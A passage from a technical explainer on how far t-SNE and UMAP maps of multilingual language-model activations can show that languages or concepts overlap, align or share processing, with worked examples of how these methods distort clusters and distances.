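# How reliable are two-dimensional embeddings as evidence about the internal organisation of neural networks?

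## What would it mean for a network to have merged two languages or two concepts?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. To see how a network arranges its inputs, researchers often collect these lists for a few thousand sentences and draw them as a scatter plot, with one point per sentence and one colour per language or topic. Most of these plots use t-SNE or UMAP, which are called neighbour embeddings because they place inputs with similar lists near one another. Researchers usually conclude that the network has merged the categories if the colours mix, and that it keeps them apart if the colours form separate clusters.

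Much of this work concerns multilingual networks. One network can handle a hundred languages, which raises the question of whether it processes a fact in the same way internally when the fact appears in English and in Japanese. But "merged" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

### From a sentence to a row of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous layer's. The vector a layer produces for an input is called an activation. Multilingual BERT, which Google trained to predict hidden words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages, has 12 layers, and each layer produces 768 numbers per token. XLM-R is a later model of similar design for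 100 languages. Much of the evidence comes from the small versions of these two models.

At each layer, a network produces one activation vector per token, so sentences of different lengths yield different numbers of vectors. To compare sentences, researchers reduce each one to a single vector, a step called pooling. Most average the token vectors, but some use only the vector of a special token added to the start of every input.

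Parallel sentences, which are translations of one another, let researchers compare languages while holding meaning fixed. If "The cat is asleep" and "Le chat dort" produce different activations, the difference is not due to meaning, except where the translation is imperfect. A researcher feeds n parallel pairs to the network, pools each sentence's activations at some layer, and stacks the results into two matrices, X for English and Y for French. Each matrix has n rows and d columns (768 for Multilingual BERT), and row i of X and row i of Y represent sentences with the same meaning. All three senses of merging concern X, Y and how later layers use them.

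### Measuring closeness

Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine of 1 even though they are about 2.8 apart. High cosines need to be compared with a baseline. In their survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) advise researchers to correct for the average cosine of the whole space, because it can be quite high. In XLM-R, Spanish and English translations have a cosine of about .98 before any extra training to bring the languages together, according to Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*.

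The nearest neighbour of an activation is the closest other activation in a given pool, so the result depends heavily on the pool. The standard test that uses nearest neighbours is sentence matching. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, took each English sentence, found the closest of 10,000 candidates in another language by cosine similarity, and counted a hit when that candidate was the translation. Guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries, so even a score of 50% is strong evidence of some correspondence. The score also depends on how a sentence is represented as a single vector. With 3,000 sentences in each of six languages, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, got .776 from Multilingual BERT when they averaged the token vectors and .639 when they used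 the vector of the special [CLS] token.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two directions gives a flat picture whose axes are fixed weighted sums of the original coordinates. The picture omits any variation outside those two directions. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, ran an equivalent calculation on XLM-R and needed a median of 335 directions per language to capture their target share of the variation.

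### Overlap

Overlap is the claim that Y ≈ X, so activations for the same meaning lie in about the same place whatever the language. The sensible standard for closeness is the distance between sentences with different meanings in one language. Overlap holds if an English sentence lies nearer to its French translation than to unrelated English sentences.

*LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition "strong alignment", in contrast to "weak alignment", which requires only that the translation be the nearest item among those in the other language. Ordinary sentence matching tests the weak condition, because the candidate pool contains no English sentences. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) gives the example of French "rapide". Under weak alignment, its closest English word is "fast", but the French words for "slow" and "cucumber" may be closer still. *Exploring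 the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) points out that a weak-alignment score can therefore be high while the two languages lie far apart.

If a network prefers answers in the same language as the question when the candidates are in several languages, that counts against overlap. Roy and colleagues built a benchmark to detect this preference. Each question has correct answers in up to 11 languages, and a perfect score of 1 requires all of them to rank above every wrong answer. When they fine-tuned Multilingual BERT on questions and answers in matching languages, with several languages in each training batch, it scored .23 and showed a severe same-language preference. When the training pairs crossed languages, the score rose to .66. So the degree of overlap depends heavily on training, even with the same starting network.

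A classifier that can identify the language of an activation is weaker evidence against overlap than it seems. Libovický and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Multilingual BERT's activations, and it picked the right language out of 73 in 96% of cases. But a small, consistent difference in one of the 768 coordinates could be enough for that, and the languages might match perfectly in the other 767.

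### Alignment

Alignment is the claim that Y ≈ XW + c, where W is a d-by-d matrix and c is one vector added to every row. The two languages have the same arrangement up to a shift, a rotation or some other linear map. (Many papers use the word more loosely, and both of Roy and colleagues' conditions are about neighbours, not linear maps.)

In the simplest case W changes nothing and only c remains, a language offset, which is a roughly constant vector separating one language's activations from another's. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, estimated it from 5,000 parallel pairs by averaging the vectors from each English sentence to its German translation. They then added this average to every English activation and looked for the nearest German one, which belonged to the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers.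 Libovický and colleagues estimated each language's mean separately and subtracted it, which requires no parallel text. *SHIFT* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline on current retrieval models.

Overlap implies alignment, because setting W to the identity and c to zero is enough to align languages that overlap. But aligned languages need not overlap. For example, three English sentences could have the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and their French translations (1, 0, 5), (0, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 5). The languages are perfectly aligned, with an offset of (0, 0, 5). Sentence matching also succeeds every time, since each English sentence is exactly 5 from its translation and slightly more than 5 from the other French sentences. Yet the languages do not overlap at all, because every English sentence has an English neighbour at distance 1, much closer than any French sentence.

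Multilingual BERT falls between this toy case and real overlap. In Libovický and colleagues' test, subtracting the language means raised sentence matching from .776 to .838, and a linear map fitted on separate parallel text raised it to .983. A shift alone accounts for a modest part of the mismatch, and a general linear map accounts for nearly all of it. The language classifier still reached 85% after the subtraction, so the activations differ by language in more than a constant offset. Chang and colleagues compared the overall shape of 88 languages in XLM-R without matching sentences. After they removed the means, the typical difference in layers six to eleven was no larger than a five-degree rotation would produce.

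The evidence against alignment would be a map (W, c) that fits some parallel sentences but fails on others. A good fit is informative only on sentences that were not used to find the map, because W has d² free entries. With fewer sentences than dimensions, some W will nearly always fit perfectly, even if the rows of Y are shuffled so that no sentence is paired with its translation.

### Shared use

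Overlap and alignment describe where activations lie, whereas shared use means that later layers work from the same internal directions whatever the language. Use is shared if adding the same vector v to an English activation and to the corresponding French one changes the output in the same way, allowing for the language of the output. For example, v might turn "France" into "Italy" in an English prompt, so that the model's answer about the capital changes from Paris to Rome. If adding v to the activation for the French prompt does nothing, or produces an unrelated word, the network does not share that direction between the two languages. Tests that change an activation inside the running network are called interventions.

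Alignment between two languages does not imply that later layers use them in the same way. Suppose the French activations are the English ones rotated by a quarter turn, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0). A rotation aligns the two perfectly, but a later layer that reads the first coordinate gets the value it needs in English and a different one in French. Del and Fishel make the same point about linear classifiers. A classifier fitted to English assigns a weight to each coordinate, so it can work on French only if those coordinates behave alike there. The distinction is even clearer between separate networks, which have no later layers in common. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, 2025) found that models trained on entirely different languages arrive at similar activations, especially in their middle layers. *Cross-Lingual Alignment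 Without Joint Training* (2026) carries activations from one single-language model into another, but has to pass them through a fitted projection first.

Two languages can overlap in a network's activations and still be processed separately. If their activations were exactly equal at every token, later layers could not treat them differently. A working language model can hardly meet that condition, because it has to continue French text in French. In practice the overlap is approximate, and small differences can have large effects. Suppose an activation consists of a number m between 0 and 1 that carries the meaning and a number g that is .05 for English and −.05 for French. One unit in the next layer computes max(0, m + 40g − 2) and another computes max(0, m − 40g − 2). For English the first unit outputs m and the second outputs 0, and for French the outputs are reversed. The activations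 for the two languages are very close, but different units process them, so a change to m could alter the English output and leave the French output unchanged. Pooling can also hide differences, since two sentences can have the same average and quite different token vectors.

Hämmerl and colleagues hold that strong alignment implies that some projection of the activations exists in which task information outweighs language information. With such a projection, a new classifier trained on one language can work on another, but only if it finds the projection. Their claim leaves open what the network's own later layers do.

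Experiments on transfer have given mixed results. *Exploring the Relationship* found that strong alignment correlates with transfer better than weak alignment does, which suggests that overlap is at least a useful sign of transfer. Veitsman and colleagues tested the link more directly by training XLM-R to bring two languages' activations closer together, for each of four language pairs. They then froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on English. When they used all their training objectives, cross-lingual accuracy at sorting sentences by topic rose by 10 to 13 points from a base of 72%, but accuracy at labelling parts of speech, on the same frozen networks, fell by 1 to 4 points from 63%. A new classifier is only a stand-in for the network's own later layers, but these results show that no single measure of closeness could have predicted the effect on both tasks.

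### Concepts in place of languages

People also claim that a network has merged two concepts, such as anger and irritation, or keeps two separate, such as lying and error. Some studies of concepts can still use translations, so the rows of X and Y correspond. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) treats MILL as a concept that exists apart from any language and has "moulin" as its French expression. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) splits each activation of a translation model into a part for the concept, a part for the language (one of 135) and a remainder.

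Sentences about anger have no counterparts about irritation in the way English sentences have French translations, so "Y ≈ X" has no row-by-row meaning. Overlap has to be defined between two clouds of points instead, for example as no classifier being able to tell them apart on new examples. Alignment is harder to rescue. Without pairs, many linear maps will carry one cloud roughly onto the other, and any two clouds with a bell-shaped distribution can be matched exactly by a shift and a stretch. A claim of alignment is therefore nearly empty unless the researcher builds pairs, for example by swapping one word in otherwise identical sentences. Only shared use keeps roughly the same meaning, because one can still test whether the same change to an activation has the same effect on inputs of both kinds.

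Most people would agree on which language a sentence is in, but concept labels depend on the researcher, who decides whether irritation is a separate category or a mild case of anger and picks the example sentences. If the anger sentences come from novels and the irritation sentences from product reviews, a gap between the clouds may reflect genre. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) looks for concepts in the activations themselves, then measures how far parallel English and Mandarin sentences activate the same ones. The excess overlap was close to zero for GPT-2, whose training text was mostly English, and higher for the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. Finding concepts this way leaves less to the researcher's discretion, though the discovery method also involves choices.

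### What a reader takes from mixed colours

The most ambitious kind of merging is what translation researchers have long called an interlingua, an abstract representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. In classical rule-based translation, an analyser converts the source text into the interlingua and a generator produces the target text from it. The rival approach, transfer, converts a structure specific to the source language into one specific to the target, with separate rules for each pair. For ten languages, the interlingua approach needs ten analysers and ten generators, while transfer needs rules for 90 directions of translation. This saving is possible only because every generator works from the same representation, so an interlingua involves shared use by definition.

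Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, applied the term "interlingua" to neural networks. They asked whether sentences with the same meaning have similar representations regardless of language, which is a question about overlap. Their abstract says only that the analyses hint at an interlingua, but their conclusion says that "visual interpretation", which meant a set of t-SNE maps, shows that the models learn a form of one.

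Readers of such maps usually take mixed colours as evidence of shared use and conclude that the network uses one common code, but a map of positions could establish at most that the languages overlap. Separate colours can lead to the opposite mistake. In the toy case with the offset of 5, every sentence's near neighbours are in its own language, so with enough sentences a neighbour embedding would tend to show two separate clusters. A reader would conclude that the network keeps the languages apart, although their arrangements are identical and subtracting the offset would lay one exactly over the other.

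## How do t-SNE and UMAP turn activations into a map?

Researchers run t-SNE or UMAP on the activations and colour the points by language afterwards, so the colours do not affect the layout. Both methods use the distances between activations to give each activation two coordinates. They first convert the distances into affinities, which measure how strongly two activations count as neighbours, and then move points on the plane until strong neighbours lie close together.

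### Affinities between activations

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, gives each activation i a probability distribution over all the others. The probability of j is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between activations i and j, the sum runs over every activation except i, and σᵢ is a scale specific to i. The numerator is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on i, so it falls very fast with distance. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

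Suppose a data set holds one sentence and four others, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from it. Its affinities depend heavily on the scale:

| Distance | Affinity at σ = 1 | Affinity at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .805 | .453 |
| 2 | .180 | .311 |
| 3 | .015 | .167 |
| 4 | .0004 | .069 |

At σ = 1 the sentence has one strong neighbour and a weak second, while at σ = 2 all four contribute substantially. Perplexity is a smooth count of these neighbours. It equals 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the distribution in bits. If k neighbours share the probability equally, the perplexity is k. In the example it is 1.7 at σ = 1 and 3.3 at σ = 2.

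The user chooses one perplexity for the whole data set, and t-SNE searches for the σᵢ that produces it at each point. Perplexity increases with σ, so the search can keep halving an interval until the perplexity is close enough to the chosen value. For a perplexity of 2, the sentence in the example needs a σ of about 1.14. A sentence in a sparser region would need a larger σ.

These probabilities usually differ between the two directions. An isolated sentence may assign a high probability to its nearest neighbour, while the probability in the other direction is almost zero because the neighbour sits in a dense cluster. t-SNE therefore averages the two and divides by the number of activations, N, which gives affinities pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / (2N) that sum to 1 over all pairs. Each point's total affinity is then above 1/(2N), so even an outlier has some influence on the layout. To save time,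 modern programs compute affinities only for each point's nearest neighbours and set the rest to zero. The number of neighbours used is three times the perplexity.

### Crowding, and the affinities on the map

SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, used Gaussian affinities on the map as well as in the original space. Its maps tended to crowd points together in the middle, which van der Maaten and Hinton attribute to what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. Doubling the radius of a ball also multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, while doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4. If points fill a ten-dimensional region evenly, nearly all of a point's neighbours within a given radius are more than half that radius away, and a flat map has far too little room for them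 at the right distance. Once the nearest neighbours are in place, the moderately distant ones have to be placed much too far away. Each of these then exerts a slight inward pull, and thousands of such pulls are enough to close the gaps between clusters.

t-SNE deals with this by measuring affinity on the map with a curve that falls more slowly. If rᵢⱼ is the distance between two points on the map, their affinity there is

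qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z, with wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + rᵢⱼ²)

where Z is the sum of w over all pairs. The curve is a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, hence the "t" in the name. At σ = 1, the example sentence has an affinity to its nearest neighbour about 1,800 times its affinity to the farthest. If the nearest neighbour is at distance 1 on the map, reproducing the four affinities exactly would put the others at about 2.8, 10 and 60. The original distances were 2, 3 and 4. The method stretches moderate distances on purpose, to make room.

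### What a misplaced point costs

t-SNE judges a layout by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

loss = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The loss is zero when the two sets of affinities agree everywhere and positive otherwise, but it does not penalise all errors equally. This is easiest to check on the single sentence in the example, with the affinities normalised for that sentence alone, as in SNE. If a map reproduces the σ = 1 column exactly, moving the nearest neighbour out to where the farthest one lies raises the loss by 4.4. Moving the farthest neighbour in to where the nearest one lies raises it by .59, less than a seventh as much. The loss weights each pair by its affinity among the activations, so the term for the separated near pair has a weight of .805 and the term for the falsely joined pair a weight of .0004. The false neighbour raises the loss only because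 it takes probability from the real neighbours.

The imbalance is at least as strong in t-SNE, where Z is a sum over the whole map. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, found that Z ends at roughly 100N on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. At that value, and with a perplexity of 30, moving a typical pair of neighbours from the same spot to 10 units apart adds about 0.29/N to the loss, while placing two unrelated points on the same spot adds about 0.02/N. The loss therefore penalises separating real neighbours much more than placing unrelated points together.

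### Moving the points

The original t-SNE starts with all points in a small random cloud. It then works out which small shift of each point would reduce the loss fastest, moves the points that way and repeats, which is ordinary gradient descent. Böhm and colleagues write the gradient for the point at yᵢ, up to a constant factor, as a difference of two sums:

Σⱼ vᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ) − (N/Z) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ² (yᵢ − yⱼ)

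Here vᵢⱼ is pᵢⱼ multiplied by N. The first sum pulls yᵢ towards the points whose activations are its neighbours. The second pushes it away from every other point. This repulsion depends only on the current layout, not on the activations, and without it every point would collapse onto the same spot.

The loss has many local minima, which are layouts that no small shift improves even though a very different layout would be better. If two halves of a cluster start on opposite sides of the map, other points can keep them from joining. Programs therefore multiply the attraction by 12 for about the first 250 rounds, which is called early exaggeration. Neighbours gather into tight clumps while the map is still small, and the clumps spread out once the factor returns to 1.

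### The same example in UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, present their method in the language of topology and category theory, but they also describe it as a computation on a graph. For each activation, UMAP finds the k nearest others, where k is the setting n_neighbors. It subtracts ρᵢ, the distance to the nearest of them, from all k distances and gives each neighbour the weight

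exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

with σᵢ chosen so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. For the sentence with neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the subtraction leaves 0, 1, 2 and 3. The weights have to add up to 2, which requires a σ of about 1.64 and gives 1, .54, .30 and .16.

UMAP always gives a point's nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is, because McInnes and colleagues want every point to have a firm link to at least one other. They also assume that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, so where the points look sparse, UMAP in effect uses a longer unit of distance.

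As in t-SNE, the weight from one activation to another may differ from the weight in the other direction. UMAP combines weights a and b into a + b − ab, the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs, which McInnes and colleagues call a fuzzy union. If the weight from the example sentence to its second neighbour is .54 and the weight back is .30, the edge between them has a weight of .68. If the sentence is not on the neighbour's own list of neighbours, the edge has a weight of .54, whereas averaging, as in t-SNE, would give .27.

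UMAP usually starts from a spectral layout, a rough arrangement computed from the graph. It then goes through the edges many times, selecting each one with a probability equal to its weight. When it selects an edge, it pulls the two endpoints together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points, five by default. It does not check whether those points are neighbours, because in a large data set they almost never are. The steps shrink over the run until the points stop moving.

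### Attraction and repulsion

On paper UMAP minimises a different loss from t-SNE. With vᵢⱼ now standing for the edge weight and wᵢⱼ for the affinity on the map, it is

Σ [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ))]

The first term produces attraction and the second repulsion. The repulsion between i and j should have weight 1 − vᵢⱼ, which is 1 for nearly all pairs because their vᵢⱼ is zero. But the program applies only five random pushes for each pull. In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) calculated that this gives the repulsion an average weight of (sᵢ + sⱼ)m / 2N, where m is the number of random pushes per pull and sᵢ is the total weight of the edges at i, usually a little over log₂ k. For the example's 5,000 sentences with k = 4, the weight is about .002 instead of 1.

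With so little repulsion, the differences between the weights hardly matter. Damrich and Hamprecht show that UMAP's effective target for the affinity between two points on the map is vᵢⱼ divided by the sum of vᵢⱼ and the repulsion weight. For the four neighbours in the example, the weights 1, .54, .30 and .16 become targets between .988 and .998, so UMAP in effect places all four as close as it can, regardless of which was nearest. They tested this on gene-activity data from the worm *C. elegans* by reversing the weights, so that the most distant of the 30 neighbours counted most. The map looked much the same, and if anything slightly better.

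Böhm and colleagues found that the details of the affinities matter little in t-SNE too. They replaced the Gaussian affinities with a list of each point's 15 nearest neighbours, all weighted equally, and got almost identical maps. Most of the visible difference between t-SNE and UMAP comes from the balance between attraction and repulsion. After early exaggeration, t-SNE normally lowers the factor on the attraction to 1. When they lowered it only to about 4, the result closely resembled UMAP on MNIST and their other data sets. Raising the number of random pushes in UMAP made its maps larger and reduced the white space between clusters, but the map did not change when they also weakened each push in proportion.

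Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022) later derived the exact relation for a close variant of UMAP in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*. In t-SNE, the sum Z changes with the layout and typically ends between 50N and 100N. Random pushes have the same effect as fixing Z at the number of pairs divided by m. For 5,000 points and five pushes, this fixed value is 2.5 million, compared with 250,000 to 500,000 in t-SNE. The layout can reach the larger sum only by moving neighbours closer together, which makes the clusters tighter. The fixed value grows with the square of N, while Z in t-SNE grows in proportion to N, so the extra tightness should increase with the number of sentences.

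McInnes and colleagues attribute UMAP's performance to its mathematical foundations. Böhm and colleagues disagree and call the compact clusters a lucky side effect of the sampling. Their evidence is strong, because they wrote a version of UMAP that minimises the stated loss without sampling, and it produced worse maps.

Each balance loses some of the data's structure. Böhm and colleagues generated 20 round clouds of points in 50 dimensions, evenly spaced along a line. From a random start and without early exaggeration, standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters but lost the line. With the attraction multiplied by 30, it recovered the line, but the clusters were almost invisible. Strong attraction also preserves fewer of each point's neighbours. On MNIST, default t-SNE kept 34% of each point's 15 nearest neighbours among its 15 nearest on the map. With the attraction multiplied by 4, the share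 fell to 12%, and UMAP's share was about as low. Neighbour embeddings aim to preserve neighbourhoods, but even default t-SNE loses most of the exact neighbours when the data have many dimensions.

### What a map does not aim to keep

The distance between two clusters of activations has almost no influence on the loss. In the previous section's toy case, English and French had the same arrangement with an offset of 5 between them. Suppose that arrangement contains thousands of sentences, and every sentence's neighbours are all in its own language. Raising the offset from 5 to 50 would then leave every neighbour list and affinity unchanged, and t-SNE would draw the same map from the same random start. No edge links the two languages, so nothing pulls them together. The gap between them on the map depends on the starting positions, the repulsion and when the program stops, so a wide gap is not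 evidence of a large language offset.

The size of a cluster is no more informative. In both t-SNE and UMAP, if all distances from a sentence double, σᵢ doubles too and the affinities stay the same. If the French activations had the same arrangement as the English ones but were spread ten times as widely, the affinities within each group would be the same, and nothing in them would make either method draw the French cluster larger. The map also loses differences in density, because each point has its own scale.

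UMAP can distort widths even when the data are already two-dimensional. Damrich and Hamprecht drew 1,000 points evenly from a flat ring and ran UMAP for 10,000 rounds, starting from the points' true positions. The ring stayed round but thinned almost to a line. This happens because UMAP's targets are near-binary, so it pulls neighbours together until their affinity is close to 1, whatever their real distance.

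Both methods can even lose the contrast between near and far. Adding 100 to every squared distance in the t-SNE example leaves the affinities unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of each affinity shrink by the same factor. The four neighbours move from distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 and 10.77, so they keep their original affinities even though they are now almost equally far away. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that a map with sharply separated clusters can come from data with hardly any separation. Similarly, UMAP subtracts the nearest distance, so it gives neighbours at 11, 12, 13 and 14 the same weights as neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4.

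The axes have no meaning, because both losses depend only on distances between points on the map. Rotating, flipping or shifting the map doesn't change the loss, so "the languages separate along the horizontal axis" is not a finding about the network.

### What each setting controls

Researchers have to choose several settings, but they lack clear guidance on how to use the existing methods, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of the field.

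Perplexity sets the effective number of neighbours in t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values, and most programs default to 30. In UMAP, n_neighbors sets the length of each neighbour list and defaults to 15. McInnes and colleagues describe setting this value as a choice of scale. Small values bring out fine detail but may break the graph into disconnected pieces. Large values show the broad layout but average away the detail.

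Either setting needs to be compared with the number of sentences per language. With 40 sentences in each language, a sentence has only 39 possible neighbours in its own language, and these can produce a perplexity of at most 39. If the perplexity is set to 50, t-SNE has to enlarge σᵢ until sentences in other languages count as neighbours, however large the offset between the languages is.

min_dist controls how tightly UMAP may pack points. UMAP computes affinity on the map as 1 / (1 + a·r²ᵇ), and min_dist determines a and b, by fitting this curve to one that stays at 1 up to the distance min_dist and then falls exponentially. It has no effect on the neighbour graph. McInnes and colleagues regard it as an essentially aesthetic setting, so one should not read anything into how dense the clusters look.

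The points' starting layout, or initialisation, affects the broad arrangement of the map because the forces act mainly between neighbours and can leave whole clusters roughly where they began. t-SNE originally started from a random layout, but some newer programs start it from a small PCA plot. UMAP starts from its spectral layout. McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP arguably preserves more of the global structure than t-SNE. Damrich and Hamprecht cite work by Kobak and Linderman that attributes this advantage to UMAP's better starting layout and finds that t-SNE benefits in the same way from a similar one.

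The random seed determines the program's random choices. In t-SNE, these are mostly the starting positions, if they are random. In UMAP, they include the edges and random points sampled at every round and the approximate search for neighbours, so two runs with different seeds always differ somewhat. McInnes and colleagues warn that these approximations can give poor results with fewer than 500 points, and a map of a few dozen sentences in each of several languages can easily fall below that.

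SNE users often ran the program several times, and van der Maaten and Hinton see little harm in picking the best map, since the purpose is to see structure in the data at hand. That is reasonable for exploration, but harder to defend when the map is the evidence for a claim and "best" means that the clusters look clearest.

### The contrast with PCA

PCA also reduces hundreds of numbers to two, but it applies the same formula to every activation. A researcher can therefore look up which coordinates contribute to an axis and add a new sentence to the plot without moving the others. McInnes and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP has no equivalent and recommend PCA or other linear methods when interpretation is critical.

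PCA also shows how much information a plot leaves out. It gives the share of the variance that each axis captures, so a reader can see, for example, that two axes capture 15% of the variance and the other 85% is missing. The final loss of a t-SNE run has no such simple interpretation.

A PCA plot also errs in only one direction, because a projection can shorten the distance between two activations but never lengthen it. Two languages that are 5 apart on the plot are therefore at least 5 apart in the network, but two that overlap may still be far apart along a direction that the plot leaves out. Distances in a neighbour embedding set neither a lower nor an upper limit on distances in the network.

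In the toy case with three sentences per language, PCA makes the offset its first axis. The plot captures 98% of the variance and shows English and French exactly 5 apart, with the three sentences in the same order in both. With an offset of 50, the gap on the plot would be 50. In a real model, XLM-R, Chang and colleagues found that activations vary along hundreds of directions, so two axes can miss most of what distinguishes one sentence from another. Neighbour embeddings became popular because they can show clusters that a PCA plot of the same data blurs together. Many studies combine the two methods. For example, Böhm and colleagues used PCA to reduce the MNIST images from 784 numbers to 50 before making their maps, so the maps could not show any difference that lay only in the discarded directions.

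## Does a cluster or a gap on the map mean one in the activations?

A cluster on a map is true if the activations also contain it and false if they don't. A missed cluster is in the activations but not on the map. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, t-SNE shows the clusters in the activations. But readers use the map to learn about the activations, so it matters more whether a cluster on the map must come from a comparable one in the activations.

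### Conditions under which real clusters appear

The main proofs concern early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies the attraction between neighbours. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that each real cluster shrinks exponentially fast on the map during this phase, down to a width that depends on how much affinity its points have to other clusters. The points have to start close together, and the step size and exaggeration factor have to suit the affinities, which the standard settings do for up to about 20,000 points. The remaining condition is their definition of a cluster. Any two points i and j in the same cluster of m points must have

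pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10Nm)

If every point spread its affinity evenly over its own cluster, pᵢⱼ would be about 1/(Nm) for two points in the same cluster, so every such pair needs an affinity of at least a tenth of that.

This condition is hard to meet. At the default perplexity of 30, modern programs keep affinities only for each sentence's 90 nearest neighbours. On a map with 1,000 sentences per language, at least 82% of the pairs within a language therefore have an affinity of zero and violate the condition.

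Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem also leaves open whether two clusters might shrink onto the same spot, though they consider this extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled it out for a narrower class of data. They proved that with high probability every point ends up at least twice as close to all the points in its own cluster as to any point outside it. Their conditions use one positive number γ for the whole data set and a typical squared distance b for each cluster:

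- No two points in a cluster have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ).
- Each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Two points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least 1 + γ log N times the larger of their clusters' b values.

The first two conditions require roughly spherical clusters, in which most points are about equally far apart. The third requires a gap between clusters. If the distances within each cluster are almost equal, γ can be close to zero, and then points in different clusters need to be only slightly farther apart than points in the same cluster.

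The proof also requires the number of clusters to be far below the fifth root of N. The theorem is asymptotic and gives no exact threshold, but on a rough reading ten languages would need far more than 100,000 sentences. The exaggeration factor must be well above √N, whereas most programs use 12. The result describes the map at the end of early exaggeration, not the one that researchers publish. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, found in numerical examples that the map changes substantially after that stage.

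### Clusters that t-SNE misses

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked both sets of conditions on real data. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition was violated by 23% of the within-cluster pairs in COIL20, a common benchmark of object photographs, and by 48% in a set of handwritten digits. In two interlocking crescents, a standard artificial test with two obvious clusters, 92% of the pairs violated it, because points at opposite ends of a crescent have almost no affinity. Even the MNIST sample that Linderman and Steinerberger used as their real-life example failed. Yang and colleagues also tested seven data sets against Arora and colleagues' conditions, and none met them at any value of γ tried from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰.

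t-SNE can work well on data that fail the conditions, such as MNIST. But Yang and colleagues found five data sets where it missed the clusters, including spacecraft sensor readings, radar profiles of forests and a million single cells. They judged each data set to be clustered because, when they sorted its table of affinities by cluster label, the high values fell into blocks along the diagonal. The t-SNE maps showed a diamond full of small fragments in three cases, a nearly solid ball in another and what they call a hairball in the last.

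They then tried to fix the three smallest cases. Perplexities from 10 to 150 did not help, nor did changing how quickly affinity falls with distance on the map. Better optimisation programs usually reached a lower loss, but their maps still showed no major clusters. Maps from a different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show them, and these maps had a *higher* t-SNE loss than the failed ones. So the fault in these cases lies in the loss itself, and running the program for longer or restarting it would not help.

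The five data sets are much larger than most collections of activations. The smallest has 58,000 points, well beyond the size at which Linderman and Steinerberger's analysis covers the standard settings. A map of a few thousand sentences may therefore miss clusters less often. The result about the loss is harder to dismiss, since it shows that a map can have a low loss and still miss clusters.

### Strong and weak clusters with the same map

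To compare the strength of clusters, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. For a given point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the data set is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, about 0 when they are barely distinct, and negative when points tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

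Their central argument uses the property from the four-neighbour example, that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's affinities unchanged. In general, the numerator of an affinity becomes

exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²)

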